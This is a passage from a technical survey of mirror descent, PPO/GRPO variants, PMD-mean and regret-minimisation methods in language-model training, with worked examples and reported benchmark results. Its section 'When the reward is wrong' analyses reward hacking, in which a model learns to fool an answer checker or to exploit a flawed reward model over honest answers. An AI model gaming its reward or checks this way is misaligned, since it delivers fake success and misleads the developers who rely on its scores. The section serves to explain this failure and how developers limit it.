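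They illustrate the theory by simulating a small problem adapted from their construction. With exact gradients and a reset every 100 steps, their method kept increasing the probability of good responses, while REINFORCE spent a long time on a plateau. The simulation confirms the mechanism, but it involves no language model, so it doesn't show how often collapse happens in practice. Large training runs provide some indirect evidence. Huang and colleagues report that the developers of ProRL, a method for long reinforcement-learning runs, found that a penalty for moving away from a fixed reference could dominate the loss and slow training, so they reset the reference periodically. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, was also trained with periodic resets.

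### How PPO and GRPO differ from mirror descent

Proximal policy optimization (PPO) and group relative policy optimization (GRPO) are widely used policy-gradient methods that also try to keep each round's policy close to the last. Both sample responses from π_t and then take one or more gradient steps on

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_t}\min\Big\{w(y)A(y),\;\mathrm{clip}\big(w(y),1-c,1+c\big)A(y)\Big\},\qquad w(y)=\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_t(y)}$$

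The advantage A(y) measures how much better the response is than expected, and the clip function keeps the ratio w between two limits. GRPO computes the advantage by sampling a group of responses to each prompt, subtracting the group's mean reward from each reward, and dividing by the group's standard deviation. Many versions also penalise divergence from a fixed reference policy.

Clipping resembles mirror descent's penalty because it removes the incentive for large changes. With c = 0.2, raising a correct response's probability from 0.1% improves the objective only up to 0.12% in one round. At that pace, reaching 50% would take 35 rounds. But clipping doesn't specify a target policy. Because responses share parameters, updates for other responses can push the ratio past the limit, and clipping doesn't bring it back. PPO and GRPO also usually clip each token's ratio separately, so a 100-token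 response could become 80 million times more probable while every token stayed within the limit.

GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, so the step size changes from prompt to prompt. In a group of 16 with one correct answer, the advantages of right and wrong answers differ by 4.1, compared with 2 when half the answers are correct. The mirror-descent step size η is therefore about twice as large on the harder prompt.

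Huang and colleagues analyse a simplified PPO with clipping, a KL penalty towards π_t, and resets. The penalty defines the target, and clipping limits the number of samples needed by keeping a few responses with huge ratios from dominating the estimate. For rewards between −1 and 1 and η = 1, their theory allows ratios from 0.14 to 7.4, a far wider range than 0.8 to 1.2. They leave open whether clipping alone can prevent coverage collapse. They also note that practical runs commonly take only one to four gradient steps per round and often omit the KL penalty, so such runs don't come close to solving the mirror-descent problem.

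### Kimi's shortcut for the normaliser

Developers can also run mirror descent as a regression, as in the self-play losses, with ηr(y) − log Z_t as the target for log(π(y)/π_t(y)). Pairwise losses such as REBEL cancel the normaliser Z_t. Kimi Team, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Kimi k1.5*, replace log Z_t with η times the mean reward r̄ of the responses sampled for the prompt:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_t}\Big(\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_t(y)}-\eta\big(r(y)-\bar r\big)\Big)^2$$

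The current model becomes the reference at the start of each iteration. The developers also reset the optimiser then, because each iteration is a new optimisation problem. SPPO makes the same substitution with win rates as the reward, since the mean win rate against the current policy is always one half.

Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026) call this method PMD-mean in *Approximation of Log-Partition Function in Policy Mirror Descent Induces Implicit Regularization*. Their paper and one by Huang and colleagues both report that Kimi K2 kept the method. K2 is a much larger model, with 1 trillion parameters, of which 32 billion are active for any token (Kimi Team, *Kimi K2*). Two later methods, OAPL and KARL, use the same squared loss but estimate log Z_t from samples, an approach K1.5's developers had also considered.

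The substitution is accurate for small steps and very inaccurate for large ones. The table gives results for a right-or-wrong reward, assuming training finds the exact minimum of the loss.

| Success rate before | η | log Z_t | η × mean reward | Success after exact step | Success after PMD-mean step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1 | 0.0017 | 0.001 | 0.27% | 0.27% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 3.14 | 0.01 | 95.7% | 7.6% |
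| 50% | 10 | 9.31 | 5 | over 99.99% | 99.7% |

In the second row, the target in the loss is to make correct answers about 22,000 times more probable. Their total probability would then be 2,200%, which is impossible, so the minimum is a compromise that changes the policy much less than the exact step does.

### The hidden penalty

Xu and colleagues prove that this compromise is the exact solution of a different mirror-descent problem, with a second penalty:

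$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\,r(y)-\frac1\eta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_t)-\frac{\lambda\eta}{2}\,\chi^2(\pi\|\pi_t),\qquad \chi^2(\pi\|\pi_t)=\sum_y\pi_t(y)\Big(\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_t(y)}-1\Big)^2$$

(They write τ for 1/η.) The number λ makes the probabilities sum to 1, and its value depends on the rewards. Because the χ² divergence squares the change in each ratio, it penalises large increases far more than KL does. In the second row of the table, moving all the way to the exact solution would raise the reward by less than 1 but incur a χ² penalty of about 3.4.

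As η grows, the KL penalty vanishes, leaving the χ² penalty, whose weight approaches p(1 − p)/2 for a right-or-wrong reward with success rate p. A large step then multiplies the probability of wrong answers by roughly e^(−ηp), compared with e^(−η)/p for the exact update. PMD-mean therefore changes the model slowly while it is usually wrong and faster as it improves.

This caution helps when there are few samples. Suppose a developer draws 16 responses at a true success rate p of 0.1%, gets one correct answer, and uses η = 10. If the developer estimates the normaliser for each response from the other 15, the target for each wrong answer is a 1,500-fold cut in probability. The exact step would cut it 23-fold, and PMD-mean's target is to roughly halve it. Xu and colleagues' analysis shows that estimating the normaliser is much less reliable than using the mean below about 1/p responses per prompt,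 or 1,000 in this example. Above that number, the normaliser estimate becomes much more accurate, but their error bounds still favour the mean when p is well below 1/η, as it is here.

Huang and colleagues prove that PMD-mean also avoids coverage collapse for policies with fixed features, but only with small steps. For C = 1,000, rewards of at most 1 and an acceptable shortfall of 0.01, their step size is about 0.02, ignoring constants and logarithms. Xu and colleagues used step sizes from 10 to 200 in their experiments.

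*DDO-RM* (Zhang, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) avoids the problem by applying mirror descent to a short list of candidate responses, where the normaliser is an ordinary sum, and then training the model to match the resulting distribution. On a 410-million-parameter model, this method picked the preferred response in 56.0% of test pairs, against 52.4% for DPO. Unlike DPO, it uses a separate reward model, so the comparison is weak evidence about the effect of the mirror-descent step itself.

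### PMD-mean on mathematics problems

Xu and colleagues trained two Qwen models on 17,000 mathematics problems, with a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and −1 for a wrong one. Each batch had 512 prompts with 16 responses per prompt, and they updated the model 16 times before generating new responses. The table gives average accuracy on the 2024 and 2025 AIME, an American school mathematics competition, with 32 attempts per problem. GSPO is a variant of GRPO that clips the ratio for the whole response.

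| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-30B |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 13.8% | 32.2% |
| GSPO | 13.8% | 44.0% |
| Policy gradient with fresh responses for every update | 18.5% | – |
| PMD-mean, η = 200 | 19.6% | – |
| PMD-mean, η = 100 | 17.6% | 42.6% |
| PMD-mean, η = 50 | 19.6% | – |
| PMD-mean, η = 10 | – | 44.0% |

PMD-mean clearly beat GRPO on both models, but on the larger one it only matched GSPO. On the smaller model it did about as well as a plain policy gradient on fresh responses. Its main advantage there was speed, because generating responses in large batches made training about 4.5 times faster per token. When Xu and colleagues estimated the normaliser from samples instead, training was highly unstable and sometimes collapsed.

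The hidden penalty probably isn't the whole explanation. With η = 200 and rewards of 1 and −1, the target gap between the log-ratios of right and wrong answers is 400, and 16 updates won't get near that. As with INPO at large step sizes, the part of the loss that is linear in the log-ratio dominates. Here that part gives a policy gradient with the mean reward as its baseline, so PMD-mean's first update has the same direction as REINFORCE's. The squared part pulls the policy only weakly back towards π_t. Xu and colleagues did find that PMD-mean lowered probabilities less sharply than the version with an estimated normaliser, and that it lowered them more strongly as accuracy rose. Both findings fit their theory, but they don't show that training reached the predicted solution.

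### When the reward is wrong

All these results concern the reward the developer supplies. Exact mirror descent converges to the maximum of that reward as long as the starting model gives some optimal response a positive probability, and the approximate versions do so under the conditions above. If the reward has a flaw, the policy learns to exploit it.

Suppose a model solves a problem 0.1% of the time and fools the answer checker 1% of the time. Both kinds of response earn the full reward, so their ratio never changes. By the end of training, the model gets a perfect score, but only about 9% of its responses are real solutions.

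A worse failure can occur when a learned reward model scores an exploit above every honest answer. Suppose an honest answer starts with probability one half and receives a reward of 1, while an exploit starts at one in a million and receives 1.1. Under mirror descent, the exploit becomes as probable as the honest answer at ηt ≈ 131 and then overtakes it. With a fixed reference policy and τ = 0.1, the exploit's probability relative to the honest answer would rise only by a factor of 2.7, however long training lasted. Resetting the reference, as MPO does, removes this limit.

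K1.5's developers dealt with the problem by filtering the data instead. They left out types of question whose answers are easy to guess, such as multiple choice, and problems that a model could answer correctly without reasoning.

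## Where else has regret minimisation entered the training of language models?

Researchers have used regret minimisation in two other ways. Some train a model to make a series of decisions with low regret, so that the model itself is the online learner. Others run a small online learner alongside ordinary training to set the weight given to each group of people, data source or safety constraint. Some papers on preference learning use "regret" to mean a different quantity.

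### Do language models already have low regret?

Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLM Agents Have Regret?*, gave language models repeated decision problems, mostly with two options. The prompt for each round listed every option's past losses but didn't include an instruction to keep regret low. The model then gave the probability with which it would pick each option next.

OpenAI's GPT-4 did well on most sequences, including random losses, steady trends and regular waves, and its regret was sometimes lower than that of standard no-regret algorithms. It also did well on the alternating losses that make follow-the-leader fail, because it recognised the pattern. Over 500 rounds of random losses, the newer GPT-4o did worse when the prompt contained only each option's total loss. Its regret grew roughly like t^0.85, compared with t^0.6 for a standard algorithm. At those rates, halving the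 average regret takes about 100 times as many rounds for GPT-4o and 6 times as many for the algorithm.

GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo had high regret on two kinds of sequence. The first added noise to the alternating losses. In the second, an adversary assigned a loss of 10 to whichever option the model favoured and 0 to the other. A model that gives its favourite 90% of the probability loses 9 per round. The two options' losses add up to 10 in every round, so the better fixed option loses at most 5 per round on average, and the model's regret is at least 4 per round. Only a model that stays close to 50/50 can keep its regret low. On both kinds of sequence, the tests couldn't rule out regret that grows in proportion to the number of rounds.

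Park and colleagues suggest an explanation for the good results. Suppose the training text contains noisy evidence about several options, followed by the name of the best one. Under Gaussian assumptions, a model that predicts this text perfectly behaves as if it added random noise to each option's total loss and chose the option with the lowest result, which is a known no-regret algorithm called follow-the-perturbed-leader. A fitted version of this rule predicted GPT-4's choices well where GPT-4 had low regret, but not on the two sequences where GPT-4 failed. These models date from 2023 and 2024, so current models may not share the failures.

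### Regret as the training loss

To train a model for low regret directly, Park and colleagues start from its worst case:

$$\mathcal L(\theta)=\max_{\ell_1,\dots,\ell_T}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\langle \ell_t,\pi_{\theta,t}\rangle-\min_{y}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ell_t(y)\right]$$

Here π_θ,t is the policy that a model with parameters θ chooses after seeing the first t − 1 losses. The expression in brackets is the model's regret on one sequence. Nobody has to label the right decision in each round, because the best fixed option can be computed from the losses.

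Finding the worst sequence is impractical, so training samples several sequences and gives more weight to those with higher regret, for example in proportion to exp(k × regret). If two sequences have regrets of 1 and 3, the plain average is 2, but the weighted average is 2.76 with k = 1 and 2.96 with k = 2. As k and the number of sampled sequences grow, the weighted average approaches the worst case. In that limit, the trained model's worst-case regret comes close to the lowest its architecture allows, given enough training data. This theorem covers every bounded sequence of losses but assumes that training finds the exact minimum.

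The experiments trained small Transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on lists of numbers. These networks had low regret on both sequences where GPT-4 failed, but GPT-4 still did better in repeated games.

Park, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Post-Training LLMs as Better Decision-Making Agents*, extended the idea to pretrained language models. Their method, Iterative Regret-Minimization Fine-Tuning, repeatedly fine-tunes a model on its own low-regret sequences of decisions, including its written reasoning. They report better decisions from open-weight models and GPT-4o mini, and say the improvement carries over to tasks with different lengths, options and wording.

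Selecting sequences by their regret could reward risky guesses as well as skill. Suppose that in each of ten rounds, a coin toss decides which of two options has a loss of 1 and which has a loss of 0. A model that always splits its probability evenly loses 5. A model that puts all its probability on one option each round also loses 5 on average, but the best of 16 attempts loses about 2. Selecting the lowest regret would favour the model that guesses, although hedging is safer against an adversary.

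### A loss for swap regret

Park and Ozdaglar studied the regret loss in a single layer of attention, the part of a Transformer that combines information from earlier in the prompt. They showed that one setting of the layer's parameters makes it behave exactly like Hedge, with a step size of order 1/√T up to logarithmic factors. At this setting the gradient of the regret loss is zero, so training could stop there.

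They also introduce a loss for swap regret, which must be low for several learners to approach a correlated equilibrium. Their network follows Blum and Mansour's method, with one attention head as the learner for each option. For example, suppose the first head replaces option A with option B 30% of the time and otherwise keeps A, while the second replaces B with A 20% of the time and otherwise keeps B. The network then plays A 40% of the time and B 60%, because these replacements leave that policy unchanged. Any gain from swapping options therefore counts as ordinary regret for one of the heads. Park and Ozdaglar prove that the gradient of the loss is also zero at the parameters that reproduce this method.

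A zero gradient doesn't prove that training reaches the point or that no better one exists. The proofs also assume Gaussian losses and that the model receives every option's loss in every round. In tests with three options and 20 rounds, a single layer trained from random parameters came close to Hedge, differing by about 2.7% of the probability on average. In a version of rock-paper-scissors, the swap-regret network's gap to a correlated equilibrium was 0.063, compared with 0.062 for Blum and Mansour's algorithm and 0.111 for uniform play. Without a rescaling of its parameters after training, the network's gap was 0.097. None of these tests involved a language model.

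### Giving more weight to the worst-served group

An online learner can also influence training from outside the model. Suppose a developer trains on preferences from three groups of people, and the model's current losses on them are 0.2, 0.4 and 0.9. The learner gives each group a weight, and its payoff is the model's loss, so it tries to find the group that the model serves worst. Starting from equal weights, one multiplicative-weights update with η = 1 gives:

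| Group | Model's loss | Weight before | Multiply by | Weight after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 33.3% | 1.22 | 23.6% |
| B | 0.4 | 33.3% | 1.49 | 28.8% |
| C | 0.9 | 33.3% | 2.46 | 47.5% |

The model's next update then reduces the weighted average of the three losses, with almost half the weight on group C. This is a constant-sum game between the policy and the weights:

$$\min_\pi\max_{w}\;\sum_g w_g\,L_g(\pi)\qquad\text{with } w_g\ge0,\;\sum_g w_g=1$$

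where L_g is the loss on group g. For a fixed policy, the best choice of weights puts everything on the group with the highest loss, so solving the game minimises the worst group's loss.

Ramesh, Hu and colleagues brought this approach into preference training in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (2024). Their method is abbreviated GRPO but is unrelated to group relative policy optimization. Each step draws an example from one group, raises that group's weight according to the loss, and scales the model's update by the new weight. A correction for group size keeps small groups from falling behind. The prompt also states the group, so the policy can answer different groups differently.

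The worst group's loss approaches its minimum at a rate of 1/√T over T training steps if the loss is convex in the parameters, as it is when a developer trains only the model's last layer. This guarantee applies to the parameters averaged over training, but the algorithm returns the final parameters. Convexity ensures that the loss at the averaged parameters is no higher than the average loss over training, a guarantee that Nash-EMA lacks.

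Ramesh and colleagues tested the method on Gemma-2B with survey answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan. They used each country's most common answer as the winning response and a random alternative as the losing one. Averaged over five runs, the weighted version lowered the loss for the worst-served country and narrowed the differences between countries, compared with ordinary IPO. Ramesh and colleagues say the method has little advantage when the groups are balanced and equally difficult, and that focusing on the worst group can lower average performance.

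A high loss may also mean that a group's labels are noisy. If one group's labels are no better than coin tosses, the expected DPO loss on it can't fall below 0.69. That group could receive nearly all the weight even though the model could still improve on the others.

### When the worst data source keeps changing

Multiplicative weights can be slow to adjust when losses change, because they depend on all past losses. If the losses in the table change to 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3 after the model's update, group C still gets 46% of the weight in the next round, although B now has the highest loss.

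In *Dynamic Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust LLM Post-Training*, Zang, Dong and colleagues (2026) found that the worst data source changed often. Across their experiments, it changed an average of 41 times per 1,000 steps in supervised fine-tuning, 31 times in DPO and 20 times in reinforcement learning. They assume that training measures the loss only on the source it has just sampled, since checking the others would take extra computation. The estimates for the other sources therefore become outdated as the model changes.

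Their regret compares the worst source's loss at each step with the lowest worst-source loss that any fixed parameters could achieve. Let μ_k(θ) be the loss on source k, k_t the source sampled in step t, and θ* the best fixed parameters. Then

$$\max_k\mu_k(\theta_t)-\max_k\mu_k(\theta^*)\;\le\;\big[\mu_{k_t}(\theta_t)-\mu_{k_t}(\theta^*)\big]+\big[\max_k\mu_k(\theta_t)-\mu_{k_t}(\theta_t)\big]$$

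The first bracket measures how much worse the model does on the sampled source than θ* would. The second measures how far the sampled source is from being the worst. Suppose the current losses are 0.2, 0.4 and 0.9, those at θ* are 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5, and training samples the second source. The brackets are then 0 and 0.5, and their sum of 0.5 is slightly above the true shortfall of 0.4.

The sampling rule, discounted UCB, tracks each source's recent average loss and adds a bonus that grows while the source goes unsampled. It samples the source with the highest total. With K sources and T steps, total regret is at most of order K^(1/4)T^(3/4), up to logarithms, which Zang and colleagues describe as the best possible rate with this feedback. At that rate, halving the average regret takes 16 times as many steps. The bound requires a smaller learning rate than is usual for gradient descent, because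 old loss estimates become useless sooner when the model changes quickly.

The part of the proof about the model's updates assumes convex losses, so the full guarantee doesn't cover ordinary neural networks. In experiments with all three kinds of training, the method improved performance on the worst source and added little computation.

### Prices on safety constraints

A similar game can enforce a safety limit. Suppose c(y) is the harm of a response and a developer wants its average to stay at or below b. Primal-dual training adds a price λ on harm and looks for an equilibrium of

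$$\max_\pi\min_{\lambda\ge0}\;\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi}\,r(y)-\lambda\big(\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi}\,c(y)-b\big)-\tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_{\rm ref})$$

The policy maximises reward minus a multiplier times harm. The multiplier rises while average harm is above the limit and falls while it is below, but never becomes negative. Unlike group weights, the multipliers on several constraints needn't add up to 1.

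Suppose a risky response has reward 1 and harm 1, a safe one has 0 for both, and average harm must not exceed 0.1. Without a KL penalty, the policy always gives the risky response when the weight on harm is below 1 and the safe one when it is above 1. If each round adds harm minus the limit to the weight, the weight rises by 0.9 after a risky round and falls by 0.1 after a safe one. Over a long run, one round in ten is risky, so the average policy meets the limit exactly, but the last policy might give the risky response every time.

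A KL penalty removes the sudden switch. With a uniform reference policy, τ = 0.5 and a Lagrange multiplier that starts at zero, the policy gives the risky response 88% of the time in the first round, then 61%, 36% and 25% in the next three. It settles at 10%, with a multiplier of about 2.1. This assumes the policy finds its exact best response to each multiplier. If the policy and the multiplier both take small steps instead, they can circle the equilibrium, as in the preference game. Optimistic updates are one possible remedy.

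### "Regret" as a shortfall from the best action

Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models*, use "regret" in another sense. Their method, Regret-based Preference Optimization (RePO), scores each step of a response by

$$V^{*}(\text{context})-Q^{\mu}(\text{context},\text{step})$$

V* is the value the best policy would achieve from this point, and Q^μ is the value of taking this step and then continuing with μ, the policy that generated the response. Both include a KL penalty. Suppose the best policy would solve a problem 80% of the time from here. Ignoring the penalty, a step has a regret of 0.1 if μ goes on to solve the problem 70% of the time, and 0.3 if μ solves it 50% of the time. RePO assumes that people tend to prefer the step with lower regret, and uses the difference in regret between steps in a Bradley–Terry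 model.

Regret in RePO is closer to Savage's original idea than to the quantity used in online learning. RePO trains on a fixed dataset and compares each step with optimal behaviour from that point on, whereas online learning compares a whole sequence of rounds with one fixed choice. Kim and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that their usage "differs slightly" from the standard one, but the difference is large enough that no-regret guarantees don't apply.

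Two earlier methods also model preferences using this kind of shortfall. Contrastive Preference Learning (2023) assumes optimal behaviour after the step being judged, so a good step has no regret even if the response later goes wrong. Like RePO, Policy-labeled Preference Learning (2025) accounts for the policy that produced the response, so a later mistake that the policy was likely to make counts against the earlier step.

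Kim and colleagues compared RePO with DPO and with KTO, a method based on a psychological model of how people weigh gains and losses. These are results for the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, with separate training runs for chat and mathematics:

| Method | Arena-Hard | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 44.5% | 87.9% | 56.7% |
| KTO | 63.9% | 90.8% | 67.4% |
| RePO | 60.1% | 90.6% | 65.5% |

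RePO beat DPO on all three tests, but KTO scored slightly higher than RePO, so the results don't single out regret as the right model of human preferences. The size of RePO's lead over DPO is also uncertain. In another comparison in the same paper, DPO scores 63.7% on MATH with the same model, which cuts RePO's lead on that test from 8.9 points to 1.8.
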